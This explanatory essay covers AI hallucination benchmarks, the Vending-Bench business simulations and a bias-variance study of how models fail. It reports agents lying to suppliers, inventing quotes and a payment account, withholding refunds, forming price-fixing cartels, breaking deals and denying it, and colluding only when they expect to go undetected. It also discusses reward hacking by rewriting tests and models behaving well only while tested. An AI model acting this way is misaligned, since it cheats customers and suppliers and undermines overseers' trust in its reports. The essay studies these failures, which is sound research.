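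**Wrong answers per question = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate**

Model A's error rate is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and model B's is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If model B had kept model A's hallucination rate, it would have made 200 errors. Compared with model A, its extra knowledge prevented 150 errors and its extra guessing added 120. With a penalty of 3 points per error, model A would score −750 and model B −360, so both would score higher by declining to answer every question.

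The hallucination rate can also rise when a model makes no new errors. Suppose model B learns the 80 answers on which it used to abstain. It now gets 680 right and still gets 320 wrong, so its hallucination rate rises to 100 percent. This matters when comparing weak and strong models, because a strong model's remaining misses may be mostly questions it answers confidently but wrongly.

The quirk affects a widely used ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10 percent and the non-hallucination rate (100 percent minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5 percent. If model B learned those 80 answers, the two measures' combined contribution to its index score would fall from 7.0 to 6.8 points. The net score doesn't have this problem and would rise from 28 to 36.

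### Results for newer models

The table shows how real models did. The percentages of wrong answers, and the hallucination rates marked "about", are calculated from published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First version* | | | |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | about 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | about 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
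| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | about 73% |
| *Version 1.1* | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | at least 45% | about 2% at most | 4% |

Gemini 3 Pro nearly fit the pattern in the invented example. Its accuracy was 14 points above the previous best, but its 88 percent hallucination rate at launch was no better than its predecessor's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

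Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was one point lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, but it gave little more than half as many wrong answers, a drop of 18 points. This pair is the best evidence in the table that guessing can change separately from knowledge.

Version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. Most models scored lower on the new set, which makes Claude Fable 5.2's result more impressive. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that it has the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered only 12 percent of the questions wrong, but that is more than half of the 21 percent it didn't get right.

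Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon is much more cautious. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that this is the lowest rate of any model that gets at least 45 percent of the questions right. But Carbon gets fewer questions right than Fable 5.2. Versions of Fable 5.2 hold the top three net scores, and with so few errors, Carbon would have placed among them if its accuracy were much above 65 percent.

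Which of the two is more useful depends on how much harm an error does. Fable 5.2 scores higher if each error cancels out one right answer. If each error cancels out nine, Fable 5.2 scores about −29 per 100 questions and Carbon scores at least 24. The comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5.2, which might have abstained more often if its instructions had mentioned the higher penalty.

### Whether size helps

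Larger models seem to know more. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4's lead in accuracy at launch might come from its size. Elon Musk had put that size at 3 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Claude 4.1 Opus, from Anthropic's larger line of models, got 36 percent right, while the smaller Haiku of the time got 16 percent.

The hallucination rate doesn't follow size in the same way. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) lists rates of 94 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and 28 percent for GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. The lowest rate in a later snapshot of the first version was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. A model can get a very low rate by refusing nearly every question, so this result doesn't make MiniCPM5-1B a reliable source of facts.

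Jackson and colleagues likewise found that a model's overall intelligence score did not reliably predict its knowledge or its hallucination rate. Guessing seems to depend more on how developers train a model than on how capable it is.

### Search tools and training to abstain

A model that doesn't have a fact can look it up with a search tool. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools improved accuracy on FACTS, a set of tests from Google. But Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

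*AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎* (張, 2026) mentions a February 2026 study in which the best model hallucinated 30.2 percent of the time even with web search turned on. The article doesn't name the study or describe its questions, so this is weak evidence about search in general. Citations can also be unreliable. Voss describes a comparison of AI platforms in which the cited source was more likely to be wrong than the answer itself on the three lowest-ranked platforms.

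A model also has to recognise when it needs to search. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model with a good sense of what it knows will look things up when it should, while an overconfident one may not. They therefore suggest that small models with low hallucination rates may suit work with tools. Such models still need some knowledge to search well, such as what an acronym stands for.

Training a model to abstain addresses the second failure. Google's models suggest that developers can make a large difference here, though the company may have used other methods too. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the Intelligence Index partly to fewer hallucinations. Including the hallucination rate in a prominent index is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, and it gives developers a reason to reduce guessing. OpenAI, where several of those researchers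 work, was slower to reduce guessing in its models. GPT-5.5 still had a hallucination rate of 86 percent nine months after their paper. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra had a rate of at most about 60 percent, judging by its net score of 44 and the accuracy of the models ranked above it.

Abstention training can't help when the model has no sign that information is missing, as with the incomplete patient histories in Song and colleagues' medical tasks. The agent may be confident, and reasonably so given what it can see, so the problem has to be fixed in the tool.

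### When someone acts on the answer

The harm done by a false answer depends on who relies on it. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-invented citations, up from about 200 a year earlier. Two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 after submitting briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases. More use and better detection probably explain much of the increase, but the increase still shows how total harm can grow while newer models make fewer errors per question.

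An agent often uses its own answer in the next step before anyone reads it, whereas a lawyer can at least check a citation before filing it. The desktop agent, for example, carried invented charges into a memo and a draft post.

Abstaining is also more complicated for an agent than on a quiz, where "I don't know" ends the matter without penalty. An agent that stops leaves the job unfinished, but it can often check a fact or ask someone before going on. Suppose acting on a correct belief earns 1 point, acting on a false one loses 3, and stopping scores 0. If the belief has probability *p* of being correct, acting on it is worth 4*p* − 3 points on average, so an agent that can only act or stop should act when *p* is above 0.75. Now suppose the agent can also look up the answer, which always works but loses 0.2 points. Checking first is then worth 0.8 points, so the agent should check unless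 *p* is above 0.95.

Long tasks raise the bar further. If a job depends on 20 separate facts and the agent has a 95 percent chance of being right about each, it has only a 36 percent chance of being right about all of them. To be 75 percent sure of the whole set, it would need to be about 98.6 percent sure of each fact. (An agent's confidence that it will complete a task is a separate matter, which researchers at Princeton have measured.)

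Counts of agent failures may not show how often a false belief was the cause. 張 cites an analysis by the company ChatSee.ai of more than 10,000 AI failures in businesses. Hallucination accounted for less than 10 percent of them, and breakdowns in carrying out work or handing it off accounted for 31.1 percent. But if an agent invents an account number and then sends a payment to it, an analyst could reasonably put the failure in either group.

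Tests for agents differ in how they treat guessing. In one set of office tasks, Artificial Analysis lets agents abandon a job they consider impossible but tells them not to do so "to escape difficulty". In another, agents can't ask the user anything, so they are told to make reasonable assumptions and record them, which is sensible provided someone reads the record.

Artificial Analysis is stricter in a test of legal work, where a document with a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement. This discourages an agent from inventing details the task doesn't require. But a document that misses any requirement also gets no credit, so an agent that lacks a required fact still loses nothing by guessing.

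## Running a simulated vending business for months

An agent that runs a business may act on a false belief for months. Since early 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, has had models try to make money from a simulated vending machine. The first models it tested sometimes failed to sell anything. Some later ones made thousands of dollars, partly by lying to suppliers and fixing prices.

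### The task

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the original simulation. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches the web for products and wholesalers, orders by email, and instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human worker, to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the variety of products. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price.

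None of the steps is hard. A person with no prior knowledge of the task, using the same tools for five hours, finished with $844.

Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year and adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). The agent still starts with $500, but the score is now its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other.

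### Early collapses

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the original test, with an average net worth of $2,218. But only three of its five runs ended above the starting $500, so those three must have averaged more than $3,300. In its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476.

Many of the collapses began on the morning of an expected delivery, when the agent assumed that the goods had already arrived because the supplier's confirmation email gave that date. It told its helper to restock the machine, and the helper reported an error because the delivery was due later that day, so the agent only had to wait.

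In one run, Sonnet announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and then accused the supplier of keeping its money. It emailed demands every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

The mistake about the delivery was a knowledge error, since the agent read the date correctly but was wrong about where the goods were. The letters to the FBI and the supplier were judgement errors, because an agent that gets an unexpected error message has good reason to check again. One o3-mini run contains an unusually clear execution error. After a similar mix-up, the model repeatedly wrote that it would move to the next day but did not call the tool to do so. It called no tools for about the last 1,300 messages of the run.

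### A real shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, while people did the physical work. Its task, according to the instructions quoted in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, was to "generate profits", but the shop lost money.

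| What Claudius did | Class |
|---|---|
| Sold metal cubes below cost because it hadn't looked up what they cost | Knowledge error |
| Told customers to send payments to an account it had invented | Knowledge error |
| Said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie | Knowledge error |
| Passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells for $15 | Judgement error |
| Gave discount codes, and some free goods, to people who asked | Probably a goal error |

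The discounts are the hardest to classify. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but was offering them again within days. If it expected the discounts to increase profit eventually, it made a judgement error. But Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant requests. In that case, it was pursuing its customers' approval instead of the shop's profit, which is a goal error.

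The shop later improved. In Fortune's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says that after six months it was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that he doubts people could do much better now. His company runs the machines, so he is not a neutral judge. Futurism reports that a similar machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom lost money.

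### Did the agents run out of memory?

An obvious explanation for the simulated collapses is that the agents forgot what they were doing. In the original test, a model could process only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 22,000 words, at a time, while a run used about 25 million tokens. Older messages dropped out of the available text, though the agent could save notes.

Backlund and Petersson tested a related explanation, that models get worse as their input gets longer. For nine models, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the context window filled up. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. The correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with larger windows did worse than those with smaller ones. Backlund and Petersson conclude that longer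 input can't be the only cause.

That conclusion is sound, but the low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its context window until day 111. The correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. Five of the nine also stopped selling within about two weeks after their windows filled, as expected if they had started to lose important information. The test itself produces part of the higher correlation, since an agent that does more each day fills its window and uses up its 2,000 messages in fewer simulated days. Still, forgetting may have contributed to some of the failures. It doesn't explain Haiku's, because Haiku still had its whole history in view when it stopped.

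A year later, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) again raised memory as a possible problem. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did better when set to reason less. At the maximum setting, the model used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so its history had to be condensed more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model lost information each time.

### Better results, with setbacks

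Scores on Vending-Bench 2 have risen quickly. Gemini 3 Pro held the record with $5,478 until February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,018, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. In July, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, as TechFeed reports. These figures aren't comparable with the $2,218 from the original test, which was shorter and counted unsold stock in the score.

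Newer models didn't always do better. Opus 4.8, released in May, did much worse than Opus 4.7 and made mistakes that Andon Labs associates with far weaker models. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, negotiated prices roughly twice as high, and often left its machine nearly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. Claude Fable 5, released in June, fell well short of Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting.

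The newer scores also show less about reliability. An average of $8,018 could come from five similar years or from four very good ones and a bankruptcy. One Opus 4.8 run spent more than $9,000 on a supplier's "membership", more than Opus 4.6 had at the end of an average year, so a single bad decision can still ruin a run. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a newer vending benchmark, makes the related point that final outcomes show little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

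### Cartels, refunds and invented quotes

Reports of dishonest conduct begin with Opus 4.6. According to Inc., it promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to send it. In its review of the year, the model listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies and put the savings at hundreds of dollars. Claude World reports that it also told a supplier it was a loyal customer "ordering 500+ units monthly exclusively from you" while buying from others, and got a 40 percent discount. It also invented competing quotes. In the Arena, it recruited all three rivals into a price-fixing cartel. Futurism adds that it steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and later denied it.

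The table shows what happened with later models. The months are those of the reports.

| Model | Business result | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | $8,018, a record | Price-fixing, withheld refunds, lies to suppliers |
| Opus 4.7 (April) | Best solo score as of June | Similar to Opus 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | Beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena | Honest tactics; accepted no price-fixing |
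| Opus 4.8 (May) | Far below Opus 4.7 | Price-fixing only, and less of it |
| Fable 5 (June) | Below Opus 4.7 | Price-fixing, a lie to a supplier |
| Opus 5 (July) | $11,182, a record | Broken agreements, invented bids, ignored complaints |

Some newer models still collude, to varying degrees. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

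Opus 5 made no false promises of refunds, but it ignored complaints that warranted them. In the Arena it broke agreements 11 times, compared with twice for GPT-5.6 Sol and once for Kimi K3, TechFeed reports. It dropped a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't disclose this for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi K3. It also offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

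Models that did better in business were not always more dishonest. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 without being dishonest, and Fable 5 colluded more than Opus 4.8 but finished behind it in the Arena. Dishonesty also doesn't seem to account for most of the money. Opus 4.6 saved hundreds of dollars on refunds, much less than its lead of about $2,500 over Gemini 3 Pro, though the discounts it got by lying may have been worth more.

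The change since 2025 also partly reflects a change in the test. The original simulation had no refunds to withhold and no rivals to collude with, and an agent that can't keep its machine stocked can't organise a cartel either. But some earlier models faced these temptations in Vending-Bench 2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down collusion and wrote in its reasoning that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains". Opus 4.8 sometimes declined too, but Andon Labs found that when it did, it usually seemed worried about being penalised.

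### Wrong goal, obedience or play

The instructions for Vending-Bench 2 tell the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance (Manthorpe, 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6*). The version of the Arena used for Claude Mythos Preview added pressure by threatening the less profitable agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on the company's tests.

The prompt may explain why the agents pursued profit, but it can't by itself explain why some of them lied to suppliers to get it. Other models had the same job and stayed honest, and Claudius, which also had instructions to make a profit, gave goods away. This weakens the reading that the agents that lied made no error of any class because they were doing what an operator who wanted profit at any cost had told them to do.

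A second reading is that the models were playing a game. Bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a dishonest employee, and the models often knew that the people they dealt with weren't real. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". But it had called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before proposing it, and it refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to get it to. If it treated everything as a game, it had no obvious reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids whatever is easiest to detect, but cautions against reading too much into one evaluation.

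Petersson's broader objection, reported by TechFeed, is that nobody has shown that models can tell a benchmark from real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life. A model that mistook a real business for a simulation would cheat real customers.

The remaining reading is that the models made a goal error, putting profit ahead of limits that the people they work for wanted them to respect. It is hard to say whose intentions count, since Andon Labs wrote "whatever it takes" but Anthropic, which trains Claude, wants it to be honest. Anthropic's own tests were more favourable. TechFeed notes that the company reported a lower rate of deception for Opus 5 than for its other recent models, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 found "no new concerning alignment properties". The vending results and Anthropic's could both be right, since a model may behave well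 in a standard audit and badly when a year's profit is at stake.

Obedience to the instructions probably doesn't fully explain the behavior, but we can't tell from the published runs whether the agent had a wrong goal or was treating the simulation as a game. Two changes to the instructions could distinguish these explanations. One is to add explicit limits, telling the agent to be truthful with suppliers, pay the refunds it owes, and make no agreements on prices, even if profits fall. The other is to keep the original wording but remove the clues that this is a simulation and state that the customers and suppliers are real people.

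| If the cause is | With explicit limits | With people the model believes are real |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong goal | Dishonesty continues | Dishonesty continues |
| Obedience to the prompt | Dishonesty stops | Dishonesty continues |
| Play in a simulation | Dishonesty stops, since the game has new rules | Dishonesty stops |

Controlled tests of specification gaming vary instructions in much the same way. The results would still need careful reading, because a model may follow the limits only where it predicts that violations will be caught and punished. Opus 4.8's reasoning included whether it would "get reported for" collusion, and the Arena gives agents a tool for reporting each other. Andon Labs could run each version with and without that tool. It should also record the refunds agents actually pay and the prices they actually charge, since NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 once refused in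 writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its rivals' prices. Andon Labs would need more than 20 runs of each version to reliably detect a difference as large as 9 in 12 against 4 in 12.

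## Whether stronger models fail consistently or erratically

An agent that cheats its suppliers because it has the wrong goal should do so in run after run, while a confused agent should behave differently each time. Repeating a task many times could therefore help tell the two apart, even when the logs don't show why the agent acted as it did. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) developed a measure based on this idea. They found that models fail less consistently the longer they work on a task, and that a model's size has no simple effect on consistency. Critics accept most of the numbers but doubt that the measure has much to do with goals.

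### Bias and variance

Suppose a model attempts the same task many times. Its bias is the gap between its average outcome and the right one. Its variance is how widely the individual outcomes scatter around that average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has bias, and one that reads two kilos high on Monday and two kilos low on Tuesday has variance. If error means the average squared distance from the right outcome, the two add up exactly:

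**Error = bias² + variance**

**Error-incoherence = variance / error**

Error-incoherence ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its average outcome is right and all the error comes from scatter.

Hägele and colleagues, who did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, associate bias with misalignment, in which a system reliably brings about something its developers didn't intend. They associate variance with industrial accidents. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They argue that if the failures of very capable models come mostly from variance, such accidents are more likely than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for.

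The idea goes back to a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), later one of Hägele's co-authors. He had five people rank 60 animals, humans, organisations and machine learning models by intelligence, and six others rank the same list by how coherently each behaved. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Because this result rests on the impressions of eleven people, it made sense to look for a way to measure coherence.

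### The arithmetic of a pass-or-fail test

Take a test that a model passes with probability *p*, and score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The right outcome is 1 and the average outcome is *p*, so:

- Bias² = (1 − *p*)²
- Variance = *p*(1 − *p*)
- Error = (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*

Dividing the variance by the error leaves *p*, so error-incoherence on a single test equals the success rate. A model that passes one time in ten scores 0.1. If training raises that to nine times in ten, the model scores 0.9, even if its remaining failures are the same kind as before.

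The link loosens with many tests, because the researchers add up the variance over all of them and divide by the total error. If *m* is the average success rate and *V* is the variance of the success rates from one test to another, the result is:

**Error-incoherence = *m* − *V*/(1 − *m*)**

The success rate is now only the score's upper limit. The score falls below that limit when a model reliably passes some tests and reliably fails others, as these invented models show.

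| Model | Success rate on each test | Average success | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% on every test | 50% | 0.5 |
| B | 80% on every test | 80% | 0.8 |
| C | 100% on six tests in ten, 50% on the rest | 80% | 0.5 |
| D | 100% on eight tests in ten, 0% on the rest | 80% | 0 |

Models B, C and D all improve on model A by the same amount, but error-incoherence rises for B, stays level for C and drops to zero for D. Error-incoherence can therefore rise simply because a model succeeds more often, unless its remaining failures are concentrated on tests it never passes.

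### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, which vary in size. The tasks were GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), the 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and safety questions, such as whether the model would resist a shutdown. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times. For the science and exam questions, the researchers used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three answers with each.

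On one safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers almost every time. The researchers picked that question because it was among the most variable.

On every task, error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty might explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. SWE-bench runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

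The arithmetic of pass-or-fail scoring can't explain this result, because models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, and lower accuracy by itself would reduce error-incoherence.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for why longer attempts scatter more. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long one can support more. The extra scatter would then come from the questions, whichever model was answering. The experiment doesn't rule this out. Either way, an agent's longer attempts would be less repeatable, so the cause matters less to someone who only wants to know when to distrust the agent.

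Long reasoning also seems to be partly a symptom of difficulty. When the researchers set the models to allow more reasoning, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. But error-incoherence rose sharply when a model reasoned longer than it usually did on the same question.

### Larger models

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on the easiest MMLU questions, but less consistent errors on the hardest. Difficulty was measured by how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about each question. Bias and variance both fell as the models grew, but on the hardest questions variance fell more slowly than bias. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

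These trends are weak. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, RobertM (2026) points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell as model size increased in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group. RobertM considers the upward slopes for Qwen3 to be noise.

In reply to the critique, Sohl-Dickstein said that two of the paper's three comparisons show a clear positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. But one of those two is the survey of eleven people, and the other uses tiny models on an artificial task. The third comparison, which uses real language models, gave mixed results.

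For the artificial task, Hägele and colleagues trained models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each model then had to descend on its own from new starting points. As the models grew, bias shrank much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

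Variance here means scatter between starting points, though. The models always took the step they rated most likely, so a second run from the same point would have followed the same path. RobertM adds that a small model that gets stuck halfway down lacks ability, and that it would be odd to call it misaligned.

### Fewer inconsistent answers, but a larger share

The multiple-choice results depend on another formula, which uses logarithms of probabilities instead of squared distances. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, worked out what it amounts to when each answer is a single letter, as it was in the comparisons of model size. Over a set of questions:

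**Error-incoherence ≈ answers that differ from the model's most common answer / wrong answers**

When the most common answer is the right one, every wrong answer also differs from it, so the score is about 1 no matter how rarely the model is wrong. Graham and colleagues ran the paper's code on made-up sets of nine answers to a question with three options. The last column shows what the squared-error formula would give.

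| Right answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Paper's formula | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the worst possible score for coherence, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine is rated very coherent. The squared-error version is less extreme but ranks the two models in the same order. Hägele and colleagues report that this version gave qualitatively similar results for reasoning length, so the logarithms don't explain everything they found.

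The formula can produce a rising trend, as this invented example shows. A small model and a large model each answer 100 questions ten times.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same wrong answer every time | 40 | 5 |
| Questions answered correctly eight times in ten | 30 | 15 |
| Questions always answered correctly | 30 | 80 |
| Wrong answers out of 1,000 | 460 | 80 |
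| Departures from the most common answer | 60 | 30 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.13 | 0.38 |

The large model departs from its most common answer half as often as the small one, but its error-incoherence is nearly three times as high because it no longer makes most of the consistent errors. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from inconsistency. Like the failure shares of coding agents, it can rise even when the rate of those errors falls.

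Graham and colleagues found this in the paper's own data. They tried four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, and they also fell on GPQA.

Hägele and colleagues write in their blog post that bias and variance both drop as models grow, and that they care mainly about the relative share of each in the error. But readers told that larger models are "more incoherent" will probably think these models contradict themselves more often, when they did so less. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the researchers accepted that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The term is "incoherence" in the conference abstract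 of *The Hot Mess of AI* and "error-incoherence" in the revised paper.

### Averaging several answers

Averaging repeated attempts can reduce variance. In one experiment, o4-mini answered each GPQA question 320 times, and the answers were averaged in groups of up to 32. Averaging *E* answers divided the variance by *E*, as theory predicts, but did not change the bias.

Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, which makes its error-incoherence 0.75. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.075 and error-incoherence to 0.43. With 16 answers, error-incoherence is 0.16 and the total error has fallen from 0.4 to about 0.12. Further averaging gains almost nothing, because the error can't fall below the squared bias of 0.1.

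Averaging repeated attempts works for quiz answers but not for most actions, because an action like deleting a database takes effect the first time. An agent could still draft several plans and compare them before doing anything irreversible, which would catch some erratic mistakes but no consistent ones.

### When training rewards the wrong thing

Bias itself can have two sources. A model's average behaviour may differ from what its training rewarded, and what its training rewarded may differ from what the developers wanted. Calling these the training gap and the objective gap:

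**Error = (training gap + objective gap)² + variance**

A coding agent that can't yet pass its tests has a training gap. If it passes by rewriting the tests, and training rewards any pass, the problem is an objective gap. Hägele and colleagues believe the objective gap was negligible in their experiments, where the right answers were clear. They worry that with a badly specified objective it would come to dominate the error, because greater capability should shrink the training gap and the variance towards zero but leave the objective gap unchanged.

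Invented numbers show how much this could change the picture.

| Model | Training gap | Objective gap | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.300 | 0.940 | 0.32 |
| Stronger | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.67 |
| Strongest | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.14 |

Nearly all of the third model's remaining error is consistent, and it comes from the one fault that didn't shrink as capability grew, a goal error in the classes used here. Anyone who had tested only the first two models would have expected the third to fail even more erratically.

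This caveat considerably limits the paper's reassuring conclusion. Hägele and colleagues therefore recommend relatively more research on reward hacking and badly chosen training goals. Their tasks were not designed to measure how often models exploit such goals, which is a question for experiments on specification gaming.

### Steady errors without a wrong goal

RobertM's main objection is that a consistent error may come from a lack of ability, in which case it isn't evidence of what the model is trying to do. Waymo's school bus violations, for example, were highly systematic but came from a false belief rather than a wrong goal.

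Knowledge errors can also be erratic, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. A model that has learned a popular myth lacks the correct fact too, but it will repeat the same wrong answer every time. On a science quiz, bias probably consists mostly of these repeated wrong answers.

Goal errors can also vary from run to run. In Andon Labs' business simulations, Opus 4.8 formed cartels in 4 of 12 runs. If those runs were repeats of one task and avoiding a cartel counted as success, its error-incoherence would be 0.67, which would class most of its collusion as erratic failure, like an industrial accident. But setting up a price-fixing agreement takes planning and several emails. Error-incoherence measures variation between runs, so it can't show whether the actions within a run serve a single aim.

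A commenter on RobertM's post points out that the best play in games such as poker is partly random, so an expert player would look incoherent by this measure.

RobertM also imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but RobertM sees no reason to conclude that it won't pursue goals against people's interests. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would still be a much better position, because any unwanted goal would differ between copies of the model and change over time. That is a fair answer for harms that need many copies to cooperate or one copy to persist for months, but a weaker one for harms that a single run can cause.

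They also disagree about a model that hides its aims and behaves well while people are testing it. Sohl-Dickstein thinks the framework easily covers such a model, because consistently achieving an outcome its developers don't want counts as bias. RobertM thinks the model would look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. Both can be right, because the bias would exist only when the model acted on its aims, which it is unlikely to do on a multiple-choice test.

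The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect erratic failures. Of all the systems that change step by step, as a language model does when it writes, almost none work steadily towards a fixed objective, so training has to produce that property. RobertM replied, quoting a passage by Claude Opus 4.5, that almost none of these systems write grammatical English either, yet training produces that without trouble. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said the point was that every useful property takes work to produce. He added that companies work hard to reduce their models' errors but not to change the mix of bias and variance. If so, the rarity of systems that pursue a fixed objective gives no reason to expect one kind of failure over the other.

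A defender of the paper in the same discussion gives a better argument for its relevance. If models become good at achieving goals before they acquire the right ones, their failures should be consistent, like those of a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right when its designers wanted it to collect a coin. Mostly erratic failures would count against that hypothesis. The defender still calls the results "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI, which seems about right.

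### Tests on newer models

Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025 with the models current then. Graham and colleagues have since used a different method to test 16 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. They argue that even a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. They therefore wrote 175 short questions that are clear and either high-stakes or easy to settle, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Each model answered every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into groups that contradicted each other.

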